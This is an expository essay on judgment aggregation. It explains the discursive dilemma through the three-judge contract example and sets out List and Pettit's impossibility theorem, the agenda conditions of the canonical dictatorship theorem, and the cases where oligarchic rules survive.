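# Judgment aggregation and the irreducibility of group attitudes

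## The discursive dilemma

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no views on connected questions into views of its own. Courts, promotion committees, company boards and political parties all do this, usually by voting. The field took shape soon after 2000, when philosophers and economists generalized a difficulty that American legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. If a panel votes by majority on each of several connected questions, its answers can contradict one another even though each judge's views are consistent. Philosophers now call this the discursive dilemma, a name Pettit gave it in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit used it to argue that some groups have beliefs and intentions starkly discontinuous with those of their members.

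### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from *The One and the Many* (1993), by the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager. A plaintiff sues a defendant for breach of contract before three judges. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Judge A finds a valid contract but no breach. Judge B finds no valid contract, but thinks the defendant did what the alleged contract forbade. Judge C finds both a valid contract and a breach.

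| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. A and B each reject one of the two conditions and therefore reject liability, while C accepts both and therefore accepts liability. Yet A and C form a majority for a valid contract, B and C form a majority for a breach, and A and B form a majority against liability. A court that adopted the majority view on every question would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, a combination that the law excludes. The inconsistency arises because a different majority supports each condition and only C belongs to both, so there is no majority for liability.

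Actual contract law is more complicated than this. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) calls the case a toy example, which Kornhauser and Sager devised because the real cases they had examined were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical.

### The vocabulary of the problem

In this literature, a judgment is a yes-or-no acceptance of a proposition. Judge A, for example, accepts that there was a valid contract and that there was no breach. List and Pettit (2002), who gave the problem its first rigorous mathematical form in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, count rejecting a proposition as a judgment only if the person also accepts its negation. A judge who makes no finding either way on the breach has therefore made no judgment about it.

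The agenda is the set of propositions, together with their negations, on which the group must form judgments. The court's agenda has six members: that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, that the defendant is liable, and the negations of these. A judgment set contains all the propositions on the agenda that a person or the group accepts. Judge A's consists of "valid contract", "no breach" and "not liable". It is complete because it includes either each proposition or its negation, and it is consistent because all three propositions can be true together under the law of contract. The judgment sets of B and C are also complete and consistent.

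A profile is a list of each member's judgment set, so the rows for A, B and C form one profile. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a group judgment set to each profile. The bottom row comes from proposition-wise majority voting, under which the group accepts a proposition exactly when a majority of its members accept it. Always adopting Judge C's judgment set would also be an aggregation rule, though an unfair one. In the example, proposition-wise majority voting turns a profile of complete and consistent judgment sets into a group judgment set that is complete but inconsistent.

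Each judge can answer the two questions about contract and breach in four ways, and the law then settles liability, so the three judges can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Majority voting gives an inconsistent result in only six of them. In these, one judge accepts both conditions, another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach, and three people can fill those roles in six ways. A group may therefore face the dilemma from time to time, and if it wants to fix a rule in advance, it still has to decide what the rule will do in such cases.

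Judgments are all-or-nothing, unlike degrees of belief, which the literature also calls credences. A judge who is 60 percent confident that a contract existed may well cast the same vote as a judge who is certain of it. A person can judge that a contract *probably* existed, but List and Pettit treat this as all-or-nothing acceptance of a proposition about probability. The mathematical theory of how to pool degrees of belief goes back to the 1960s, and according to Mongin, its researchers and those who study judgment aggregation have been almost unaware of each other's work.

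The contrast between judgments and preferences is less clear. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, hold that people are sovereign over their own preferences. A diner who likes one restaurant has no reason to reconsider on learning that a friend likes another. A judgment, however, is correct or incorrect by a standard outside the person who makes it, so judging a contract valid does not make it valid. For List and Pettit, the difference is that preference aggregation seeks a group ranking of the options on each issue and treats the issues as independent, whereas the questions in judgment aggregation are connected. Mongin sees preference as a special case of judgment, since to prefer a long monthly meeting to short weekly ones is to judge the long meeting preferable. The Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who studied voting in the 1780s, had already described a voter's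 preferences as the acceptance or rejection of propositions of the form "A is preferable to B", and observed that majorities could adopt an "inconsistent system" of them.

### Doctrinal paradox and discursive dilemma

The table contains two different problems, and writers often treat them as one. Kornhauser and Sager were concerned with the choice of procedure. The judges can vote directly on liability, which philosophers now call the conclusion-based procedure, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Or they can vote on the contract and on the breach and then apply the law to the results, which is called the premise-based procedure, and the defendant loses. The doctrinal paradox is that, for some profiles, the two procedures give different verdicts. Mongin explains that the conclusion-based procedure respects each judge's deliberation right up to the verdict that the judge would have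 given alone, while the premise-based procedure ensures that the court's verdict rests on the kind of reasons that the law allows. Kornhauser and Sager held that neither procedure is always superior, and proposed that a court facing the paradox should discuss which one to use and take a "metavote" on it.

Historians of the subject disagree a little about where the paradox first appeared. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) credits the contract example to Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986) and the name to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, and adds that Vacca had already given a similar example in 1921. Mongin says that the 1986 article is the wrong reference, and that both the paradox and its name date from 1992, though the paradox became central only in 1993. The abstract of the 1986 article gives Mongin some support, since it seems to be a step towards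 the paradox but not yet a statement of it. In it, Kornhauser and Sager maintain that a court whose judges each act consistently from case to case will itself act consistently, but warn that the same does not simply hold for coherence, which also depends on whether the judges share an understanding of what coherence requires.

Pettit extended the problem beyond the courtroom. Pettit preferred "discursive" to "doctrinal" because the difficulty can affect any group that makes judgments on the basis of reasons, whether or not it has a body of legal doctrine, and "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice and not, strictly speaking, a paradox. In one of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them can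 bear the loss. If three workers each reject a different premise, every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice. The majority's premises therefore support a conclusion that nobody accepts, whereas in the contract case one judge accepts it.

The other change concerned what goes wrong. List and Pettit define the discursive dilemma as a contradiction among the propositions that the group accepts, not as a clash between two procedures. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, writes the court's contradictory set as {*v*, *b*, *d* ↔ (*v* ∧ *b*), not-*d*}, where *v* stands for a valid contract, *b* for a breach and *d* for the duty to pay damages. The third item is the law, which says that damages are due if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach. In this version the judges also vote on the law, and accept it unanimously. No one has to say which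 propositions are premises and which is the conclusion.

List shows how general the problem is with the example of a government that must decide whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care *if* it can afford a deficit, and whether it should spend more on health care. One third of the members accept all three propositions. Another third accept that the government can afford a deficit but reject the other two, and the remaining third accept only the conditional. Majorities therefore accept that the government can afford a deficit and that it should spend more on health care if it can, but a majority rejects spending more. These majority judgments are logically inconsistent, even without a statute or other outside rule connecting the propositions.

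Mongin grants that this shift made a general theory possible, since propositions are often hard to sort into premises and conclusions. But he insists on keeping the two problems apart, because the reformulation drops a distinction that mattered to the lawyers, between the issues and the case. That distinction gives a court's decision its structure, and a theory that treats all propositions alike loses the connection with legal reasoning. Mongin also doubts that the legal rule belongs among the propositions on which the court votes. Its logical form may be more complex than a simple "if and only if", the judges need not settle it by the same procedure as the facts, and it may be a command or a rule, and so not a proposition.

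These are good objections for courts, since three judges deciding a contract case do not ordinarily vote on what contract law is. But they do not remove the inconsistency. List keeps the legal rule off the court's agenda and treats it as a fixed constraint on what counts as consistent, and the majority judgments on the contract, the breach and liability still violate it. Mongin's distinction does show that a court can run into the doctrinal paradox without contradicting itself. If the court votes only on liability and announces only that verdict, it has no judgments on the contract or the breach with which the verdict could conflict. Whether a group becomes inconsistent depends on how many of the connected questions it takes a view on.

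### Why a group cannot shrug it off

Some groups can safely ignore the mismatch. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the quality of the food but disagree about which place is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants to go to the bistro because it is close. If the friends voted on the reasons, they would decide that quality should settle the choice and that the ribs are better, so they would go for ribs. If they voted on the restaurants, they would go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think it obvious that the friends should go to the bistro and that nobody need ask for their reasons. The friends want a choice that suits most of them, and they don't have to justify it to anyone.

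Pettit argues that a group pursuing a purpose over time has to form judgments about its opportunities and the best means to its end, and that it builds up a record of them. Sooner or later, only one answer to a new question will be consistent with that record. Voting on conclusions alone therefore does not protect such a group from inconsistency, as it might seem to protect the court, because the group's earlier conclusions become premises for later questions. The group can contradict itself over a year even if it never votes on two connected propositions on the same day.

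Pettit gives the example of a political party whose members vote by majority against raising taxes in March, for more defence spending in June, and for more spending on other things in September. One member opposes new taxes and would fund defence by cutting other spending, another opposes new taxes and would cut defence to fund other spending, and a third accepts higher taxes and more spending of both kinds. Each of these positions is consistent, but the party's policies are not, at least if it will not borrow, which Pettit assumes without saying so. The policies cannot all advance one programme, and Pettit thinks that voters would make the party a "laughing-stock".

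The other half of the argument concerns whether a group can answer for its judgments. Pettit calls a group "conversable" if others can take its stated reasons at face value and hold it to them later. Suppose someone asks the workers' firm why it has not bought the guard. By majority vote, the firm accepts that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss is bearable, but refuses to buy it. The firm can give no reason, because nothing it accepts supports the refusal. In the contract case, a court that reported the majority view on every question would likewise have no reason to give the losing plaintiff. Nobody could contest such a decision by showing that a reason behind it was false.

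Pettit considers a possible exception for panels of judges, who often publish their own opinions, so perhaps it is enough to hold each judge to account and not the court as a body. Pettit replies that a group outlasts its members and often has too many of them for anyone to question individually, though this applies more strongly to a large party or a public agency than to a bench of three whose opinions anyone can read. A more fundamental reply is that when a group votes only on the conclusion, the result depends partly on how far the majorities behind the different premises happen to overlap, and that overlap is not a reason a critic could challenge. Pettit allows that a group may live with an occasional contradiction, openly or covertly, but a group that did so generally could not be an effective or credible agent.

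List and Pettit describe the resulting choice as one between individual responsiveness and collective rationality. If the group decides each proposition by its members' votes on it, it may contradict itself. To keep its judgments consistent, it may have to overrule a majority on at least one of them, and it has some freedom about which. The premise-based court overrules the majority on liability. It could instead keep the majority's verdict of "not liable" and give up its finding of a breach, though a majority supports that finding too.

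The case of the three judges raises a question about every group that acts on its judgments and has to answer for them. Can a rational group's attitudes be a simple function of its members' attitudes, with the members' views on each proposition determining the group's view on that same proposition? Proposition-wise majority voting is a function of this kind, and it fails in the contract case. List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting, so a different way of counting votes would not necessarily solve it.

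## List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

Proposition-wise majority voting gives every member an equal say and settles each question by counting only the votes on that question. Rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity do the same. List and Pettit asked whether any rule of this kind could guarantee that a group's judgments are complete and consistent, and their 2002 article contains List's proof that none can.

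The theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two atomic propositions, *P* and *Q*, together with their conjunction *P* ∧ *Q* ("*P* and *Q*") and the negations of all three. An atomic proposition is one that contains no logical connective such as "not", "and" or "if". In the contract case, *P* is the proposition that there was a valid contract and *Q* the proposition that there was a breach. Liability plays the part of *P* ∧ *Q*, because the law makes the two equivalent. The agenda may contain other propositions as well. For every such agenda, the following holds:

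> No aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and also gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set for every profile.

List notes that the result also holds if the agenda contains "*P* or *Q*" or "if *P* then *Q*" instead of the conjunction, so it applies to the government that disagreed about the budget deficit.

A judgment set is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from the propositions already in it. List and Pettit add this requirement because they use "consistent" in a weaker sense than usual, which excludes only accepting a proposition together with its negation. The majority's judgments in the contract case are consistent in this sense, but they are not closed, because the majority accepts that there was a contract and a breach without accepting liability. A closed set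 that is weakly consistent is also consistent in the ordinary sense, and a complete set that is consistent in the ordinary sense is always closed. List's later statement of the theorem therefore requires only complete and consistent judgments.

### The three conditions

Universal domain requires the rule to give a result for every possible profile in which each member's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. The reason for the condition is that a group usually adopts its rule before it knows how its members will disagree. Proposition-wise majority voting meets the condition because a group can count the votes in any profile, even if the result is sometimes inconsistent. A rule that lets a jury report only when all its members agree violates the condition if a hung jury counts as giving no result. If a hung jury instead counts as accepting nothing, the rule meets the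 condition, but the jury's judgments are incomplete.

List and Pettit admit that real people seldom have judgment sets as orderly as the condition assumes. This makes their theorem stronger, because a rule that also had to handle disorderly judgment sets would still have to handle all the orderly ones.

Anonymity requires the group's judgments to stay the same if members swap judgment sets. If Judge A had held B's views and B had held A's, the court should have reached the same result. The idea is that the size of a majority may matter, but not who belongs to it. Majority voting meets this condition. A dictatorship, which in this literature means a rule that always adopts one particular member's judgment set, violates it. So does a rule that gives a committee's chair a casting vote.

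Systematicity has two parts. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that same proposition. Neutrality requires the pattern of dependence to be the same for every proposition. Formally, there must be a single function *f* that turns any list of the members' votes into a 1 or a 0, and the group accepts a proposition φ exactly when

*f*(δ₁(φ), δ₂(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1,

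where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member *i* accepts φ and 0 if not. In the contract case, the list of votes for a valid contract is (1, 0, 1). If *f* gives 1 for that list, the court must accept any proposition that A and C accept and B does not, whatever it is about. Majority voting meets this condition too.

The premise-based procedure breaks independence. In the original case, the court found the defendant liable. If A and B had each rejected both the contract and the breach, while C still accepted both, the votes on liability would have been the same, with only C in favour, but the court would have found the defendant not liable. A club that passes ordinary motions by a simple majority but changes its constitution only by a two-thirds majority breaks neutrality and keeps independence.

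The table compares four rules for a group with an odd number of members and the agenda of *P*, *Q*, *P* ∧ *Q* and their negations. Under the unanimity rule, the group accepts only what every member accepts.

| Rule | Universal domain | Anonymity | Systematicity | Complete | Consistent and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition-wise majority voting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
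| Premise-based procedure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### The proof

The proof begins by showing that, under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. In the contract case, A and C accept the contract, and B and C accept the breach. If A and B exchange judgment sets, anonymity ensures that the court's judgments stay the same. After the exchange, B and C accept the contract, just as they accepted the breach before. By systematicity, the court therefore accepts the contract after the exchange if and only if it accepted the breach before. Since the exchange did not change the court's judgments, the court must have accepted either both propositions or neither.

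The same reasoning works for any two propositions with equally many supporters, in a group of any size, because members can always exchange judgment sets so that the supporters of one proposition become the supporters of the other. Universal domain ensures that the rule still gives a result after the exchange.

Suppose next that the group has an even number of members, and that half accept *P* while the other half accept not-*P*. The two propositions have equally many supporters, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves its judgments incomplete. This step does not depend on the logical connections between *P*, *Q* and *P* ∧ *Q*. Endriss (2016), in a handbook chapter also called *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this a much more fundamental impossibility, since it arises even when the agenda contains only two unconnected propositions and their negations. Real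 groups break ties by giving someone a casting vote, which violates anonymity, or by letting a tied motion fail, which violates systematicity because it treats a motion and its negation differently.

One might suspect that the whole theorem is a roundabout way of saying that votes can be tied. List and Pettit anticipated this, and the case of an odd number of members shows that it is wrong. Let the number of members, *n*, be odd and at least 3, and consider a profile in which

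- (*n* − 1)/2 members accept both *P* and *Q*,
- one member accepts only *P*,
- one member accepts only *Q*, and
- (*n* − 3)/2 members accept neither.

*P* then has (*n* − 1)/2 + 1 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, and so does *Q*. Everyone outside the first group accepts not-(*P* ∧ *Q*), which makes 1 + 1 + (*n* − 3)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters again. With three members, this is the profile of the contract case. With five, it looks like this:

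| | *P* | *Q* | *P* ∧ *Q* | not-(*P* ∧ *Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 5 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Since *P*, *Q* and not-(*P* ∧ *Q*) have three supporters each, the group must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure commits it to *P* ∧ *Q*, whose negation it has also accepted. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept not-*P*, not-*Q* and *P* ∧ *Q*, which are inconsistent because *P* ∧ *Q* implies *P*. Either way, the group contradicts itself, so no rule can meet all the requirements.

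Majority voting leads to the contradiction between *P*, *Q* and not-(*P* ∧ *Q*). A perverse rule under which the group accepts whatever a minority accepts leads to the contradiction between not-*P*, not-*Q* and *P* ∧ *Q*, which have two supporters each. Other ways of counting supporters would not help. In a group of five, any rule based only on the number of supporters must specify, for each number from 0 to 5, whether that many is enough. When *k* members accept a proposition, 5 − *k* accept its negation. For the group always to accept exactly one of the two, the rule must count as enough one number from the pair 0 and 5, one from 1 and 4, and one from 2 and 3. There are eight such rules, including majority voting. Under each, the group accepts either the propositions with exactly three supporters or those with exactly two, and the table shows that it contradicts itself in both cases.

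### How much the conditions ask of a group

List and Pettit consider anonymity compelling, and it has attracted less criticism than the other two conditions, although many organizations give some people more say than others. Giving it up helps little if the group keeps every other requirement. List reports that Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006 that only dictatorships then remain.

Universal domain is more open to dispute. In 2002, List and Pettit called it "scarcely contestable", arguing that a procedure can hardly be fully satisfactory if its success depends on which views the members happen to hold. *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), Gaus's comment on List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*, describes their analysis of group rationality as constructivist and contrasts it with an ecological approach inspired by the economists Friedrich Hayek and Vernon Smith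 and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Roughly, an ecological theorist judges a rule by how well it serves people in the circumstances in which they use it. By that standard, universal domain can seem to ask too much, because it gives a profile that will never arise in a group the same weight as one that arises every week.

In the later review, List allows that groups differ in how much their members disagree. A panel of experts may disagree less than a large and varied electorate, and so be less likely to produce the profiles on which majority voting fails.

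A homogeneous group may therefore be able to do without universal domain. But few groups escape the theorem this way, because its proof uses so little of the domain. For a group with an odd number of members, the proof needs only the pattern of disagreement above, whichever members fill the roles. In a group of five, two people accept both propositions, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second, and one accepts neither, which is not an unusual split.

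With three members, majority voting produces a contradiction on about 9 percent of the possible profiles. With five members, it does so on 150 of 1,024, or about 15 percent. If all profiles were equally likely, a court of three would have a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one contradiction in ten unrelated cases. Judges who hear the same evidence tend to agree more often than that assumption implies, so the real figure may well be much lower. Relaxing universal domain is easiest to justify for a group that decides a few questions and has good reason to expect agreement, and much harder to justify for a group that must act on its judgments for years and cannot predict how its members will divide.

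Critics reject systematicity more often than any other condition. Mongin calls it a "questionable axiom" and sees little in its favor except that many voting rules satisfy it. List and Pettit describe it as "undeniably a demanding condition", because it forbids the group to consider what a proposition is about. They suggest a milder version that requires the same treatment only for propositions with the same logical form, and leave open whether the impossibility would survive the change.

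They defend the full condition by arguing that a group should be even-handed between propositions. If it decides some questions by majority vote and others another way, it needs a reason for the difference, and its members may not agree on one. People differ about which propositions are the premises. In the workers' firm, one worker may start from the danger, the guard and the cost, and reason towards the pay sacrifice. Another may be surest that the sacrifice is wrong, and conclude that one of the premises must be false. Both reason correctly, but a firm that votes only on the premises has already sided with the first.

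Independence has a separate defence, which Mongin attributes to Dietrich. If the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, nobody can change it by adding other questions to the agenda or removing them. The contract case shows the danger, since whoever decides whether the contract and the breach go on the agenda as premises also decides which side wins. But Mongin cites work by Cariani, Pauly and Snyder showing that the group's choice of language for its propositions can still affect the result.

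Chapman (2002), in *Rational Aggregation*, draws on the law to argue against systematicity. Chapman argues that reasons have a logical structure that preferences lack, and that this structure gives some of a group's judgments priority over others. A common-law court settles the issues first and lets the verdict follow, so votes on the issues take priority over votes on the verdict. Systematicity prohibits this kind of priority. Chapman concludes that reasoned judgments are not as prone to incoherence as preferences.

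Chapman's argument is persuasive for courts, where legal doctrine identifies the issues before the judges vote. It is less persuasive for the workers' firm or the government with its deficit, where members may disagree about which judgments come first. It also does not refute the theorem, since List and Pettit accept that a group can stay consistent by giving some propositions priority. The dispute is over whether the group loses anything by doing so. A court that follows Chapman's order still overrules two of its three judges on the verdict, and Chapman would have to reply that the court never had an independent reason to count their votes on it.

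Systematicity also requires a group to treat a proposition and its negation alike, which many institutions deliberately do not do. A court might, for example, require the plaintiff to persuade every judge on every point. It would find that there was a valid contract if all three judges thought so, and otherwise that there was none, and it would decide breach and liability in the same way. This rule gives a result for every profile, treats the judges equally and satisfies independence. Its judgments are always complete and consistent, because all the judges accept liability exactly when they all accept both the contract and the breach. In the contract case, the court would find no valid contract, no breach and no liability. It would overrule the majority on two of the three questions, and any single judge could defeat any claim, but a legal system that wanted a very heavy burden of proof might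 accept these consequences.

The theorem does not exclude this rule, because the rule requires more support for a proposition than for its negation and so violates neutrality. But it works only for some agendas. If the judges also vote on the legal rule that connects contract and breach with liability, the same procedure can produce a contradiction. Later theorems show that for many agendas, independence and a few mild conditions exclude every rule except dictatorship.

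## Which sets of propositions make aggregation impossible

After List and Pettit's theorem, researchers dropped neutrality, the half of systematicity that is harder to defend, and kept only independence, which requires the group to decide each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone. Most researchers added a mild condition called unanimity preservation, which requires the group to accept any proposition that every member accepts.

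They then asked which agendas leave such a group with no rule except dictatorship. Majority voting works if the propositions are logically unconnected. Aggregation gets harder as the connections increase, and by 2010 several teams had worked out exactly which connections leave dictatorship as the only rule.

### The case for independence

Dietrich defends independence on the grounds that it stops whoever draws up the agenda from changing the result. This protection also requires the group to keep counting the votes on a proposition in the same way when the agenda changes, because independence itself only compares profiles on one fixed agenda.

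*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama 2018) gives further reasons to require independence. A group may settle its questions at different meetings or through different representatives, without seeing the other votes. It may have to choose a voting method before it knows which questions will come up. An independent rule is also easy to explain to the public. Nehama also reports a proof by Dietrich and List that any rule without independence sometimes lets a member get the judgment they want on one question by misreporting their views.

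Chapman's argument from the structure of reasons counts against independence as well as systematicity, and Nehama concedes that the impossibility theorems can also count as evidence against independence, since consistency is the more natural demand. The defence of independence is strongest for groups that decide issues piecemeal over a long period, but these groups are also the most likely to contradict themselves. Pettit's political party, which votes separately in March, June and September, is an example.

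### How propositions constrain one another

The exact conditions on agendas use the idea of a minimally inconsistent set, which is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. In the court's agenda with the legal rule included, *v* stands for a valid contract, *b* for a breach, *d* for the duty to pay damages, and *r* for the rule that damages are due if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach. The set {*v*, *b*, *r*, not-*d*} is minimally inconsistent. The set {not-*v*, not-*b*, *r*, *d*} is inconsistent but not minimally so, because it remains inconsistent without not-*b*.

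Apart from the pairs that consist of a proposition and its negation, this agenda contains six minimally inconsistent sets:

- {*v*, *b*, *r*, not-*d*} and {*v*, *b*, not-*r*, *d*}
- {not-*v*, *r*, *d*} and {not-*b*, *r*, *d*}
- {not-*v*, not-*r*, not-*d*} and {not-*b*, not-*r*, not-*d*}

A proposition *p* conditionally entails a proposition *q* if *p* and other propositions on the agenda together entail *q*, and those other propositions are consistent with *p* and also consistent with not-*q*. Every minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions supplies such entailments, because any member, together with all but one of the others, entails the negation of the remaining one. For example, {*v*, *b*, *r*, not-*d*} is minimally inconsistent, so a valid contract conditionally entails damages, given the breach and the rule.

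An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. On the court's agenda, a chain even leads from "valid contract" to "no valid contract". Given a breach and the legal rule, a valid contract entails damages. Given a breach and the falsity of the rule, damages entail that there was no valid contract, because a valid contract, a breach and damages would together make the rule true. A chain also leads back, because the absence of a valid contract entails damages if the rule is false, and damages entail a valid contract if the rule is true. Similar links connect the breach, the rule and all the negations, so the agenda is path-connected.

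The links in such a chain rely on different background assumptions, here first the rule and then its negation, so the chain is not a proof and nobody could use it to reason from a contract to no contract. The chain matters because a group's aggregation rule has to work for every profile, including profiles where all the members share the assumptions behind one link and profiles where they all share the assumptions behind the next.

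The other condition is that the agenda be even-number negatable, meaning that it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are replaced by their negations. The court's agenda meets this condition because replacing *v* and *b* in {*v*, *b*, *r*, not-*d*} by their negations gives the consistent views of a judge who accepts the law, finds neither a contract nor a breach, and awards nothing.

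### The canonical theorem

Mongin calls the central result of the field the canonical theorem, and it has two main forms. Both concern rules that give a complete and consistent group judgment set for every profile of complete and consistent individual ones. Nehring and Puppe proved the first, initially in a 2002 working paper on a related problem:

For a group of two or more members, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy independence, unanimity preservation and monotonicity if and only if the agenda is path-connected.

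Monotonicity means that additional support for a proposition that the group already accepts never causes the group to reject it. Dokow and Holzman showed in 2010 that the theorem can do without this condition if the agenda is a little richer:

For a group of three or more members, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy independence and unanimity preservation if and only if the agenda is path-connected and even-number negatable.

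Dietrich and List had independently proved half of this result, that the two agenda conditions are sufficient to leave only dictatorship. The conditions are also necessary, so on any agenda that lacks either one, some non-dictatorial rule satisfies all the requirements.

The agenda of *P*, *Q* and "*P* if and only if *Q*" shows why the second form needs its extra condition. It is path-connected, but negating two members of any of its minimally inconsistent sets leaves the set inconsistent. A group of three can avoid contradiction by accepting exactly those propositions that an odd number of members accept. Suppose one member accepts all three propositions, another accepts only *P* and the third accepts only *Q*. The group then rejects *P* and *Q*, which have two supporters each, and accepts "*P* if and only if *Q*", which has one. This result is consistent, but the rule is absurd, since the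 group stops accepting a proposition with one supporter when a second person accepts it. Nehring and Puppe's monotonicity condition excludes the rule directly. In *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, Szegedy and Xu (2018) report that Dokow and Holzman doubted whether agendas that only such rules can handle should count as possibilities.

Szegedy and Xu also sharpened the theorem, and *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) states the refined version. If an agenda allows any non-dictatorial rule that satisfies independence and unanimity preservation, it allows at least one of three simple rules. The first is majority voting among three members. The second has three members accept a proposition when an odd number of them do. The third is a rule for two members that requires both to accept some propositions but only one to accept others. To find out whether a committee's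 agenda allows a non-dictatorial rule of this kind, one can therefore test a few small rules instead of searching through all possible ones.

The table applies the two conditions to four agendas. The first comes from Szegedy and Xu, who imagine a jury voting on whether the suspect had a knife and whether the suspect was the murderer. The jurors all agree that the murderer must have had a knife. Every juror who votes that the suspect was the murderer therefore also votes that the suspect had a knife, so whenever a majority accepts the murder claim, a majority also accepts the knife claim.

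| Agenda, with negations | Path-connected | Even-number negatable | A rule that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, murderer | No | Yes | Majority voting, with an odd number of jurors |
| *P*, *Q*, *P* and *Q* | No | Yes | Accept only what all members accept, and otherwise accept the negation |
| *P*, *Q*, *P* if and only if *Q* | Yes | No | Accept what an odd number of members accept, in an odd-sized group |
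| Contract, breach, damages, legal rule | Yes | Yes | Only dictatorship |

Majority voting can produce contradictions in the third agenda, as in the last. Mongin states that majority voting in a group with an odd number of members is always consistent if and only if no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members.

### How decisiveness spreads

The court's agenda is small enough to show why dictatorship is the only rule that meets the conditions. A set of judges is *decisive* for a proposition if the court accepts the proposition whenever exactly those judges accept it. Under independence, votes on other propositions do not affect whether a set is decisive.

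Suppose a set *C* of judges is decisive for the contract. Consider a profile in which every judge accepts the breach and the legal rule, but only the judges in *C* accept the contract. Since the judges are consistent, only those in *C* accept damages. The court accepts the breach and the rule by unanimity preservation, and the contract because *C* is decisive for it. To be consistent and complete, it must also accept damages, which only the judges in *C* support, so *C* is decisive for damages too. The same reasoning works for every conditional entailment, with the background assumptions accepted unanimously. On a path-connected agenda, a set that is decisive for one proposition is therefore decisive for all of them. Neutrality, which List and Pettit had to assume, follows from independence and unanimity preservation on these agendas.

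Suppose that two sets of judges, *C* and *D*, are both decisive. Let every judge accept the legal rule, exactly those in *C* accept the contract, and exactly those in *D* accept the breach. Constructing this profile requires even-number negation, since it may need judges who accept the legal rule but neither the contract nor the breach. Exactly the judges who belong to both sets then accept damages. The court accepts the contract and the breach, so it must accept damages, and the overlap of *C* and *D* is therefore also decisive. Repeating this step leads to a smallest decisive set, contained in every other. This set cannot be empty, because the court rejects whatever all its judges reject.

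If the smallest decisive set had two or more members, they could disagree about the contract. Then neither the judges who accept the contract nor those who deny it would include the whole set, so neither side would be decisive. The court would have no judgment on the contract, which would violate completeness. The smallest decisive set must therefore contain a single judge, and the court always agrees with that judge. With some extra steps, the argument covers every agenda that meets the two conditions.

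This proof relies heavily on unanimity preservation, which Mongin argues can mislead despite sounding harmless. Suppose that three people all accept "*p* or *q* or *r*", one because of *p* alone, another because of *q* alone and the third because of *r* alone. A majority rejects each of *p*, *q* and *r*. If the group still accepts the disjunction, it contradicts itself, even though it voted only on three logically unconnected questions. Mongin calls agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity", and it is less clear that a group should defer to it than to agreement for shared reasons. The workers who all opposed the pay sacrifice, each for a different reason, are an example. Anyone who thinks their firm could reasonably overrule them rejects unanimity preservation, a premise of the canonical theorem.

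### Where oligarchies survive

If the judges take the law for granted instead of voting on it, the agenda shrinks to the contract, the breach and damages, with their negations, and has the same structure as *P*, *Q* and "*P* and *Q*". Its minimally inconsistent sets, again leaving aside a proposition and its own negation, are {*v*, *b*, not-*d*}, {not-*v*, *d*} and {not-*b*, *d*}. None of them contains two negative propositions, so no conditional entailment leads from a negative proposition to a positive one. A valid contract conditionally entails that there was no breach, given that no damages are due. But no chain of conditional entailments leads from "no breach" back to "valid contract", so the agenda is not path-connected.

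The last step of the proof then fails. A set of judges that is decisive for the contract need not be decisive against it, so the smallest decisive set can have several members. Under such a rule, called an oligarchy, the court accepts each of the three propositions (contract, breach and damages) if all the judges in that set accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. Nehama reports that oligarchies are the only independent and always consistent rules on this agenda, apart from those that reject one of the premises regardless of what the judges think. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If the oligarchy includes every judge, the plaintiff must persuade all of them on every point.

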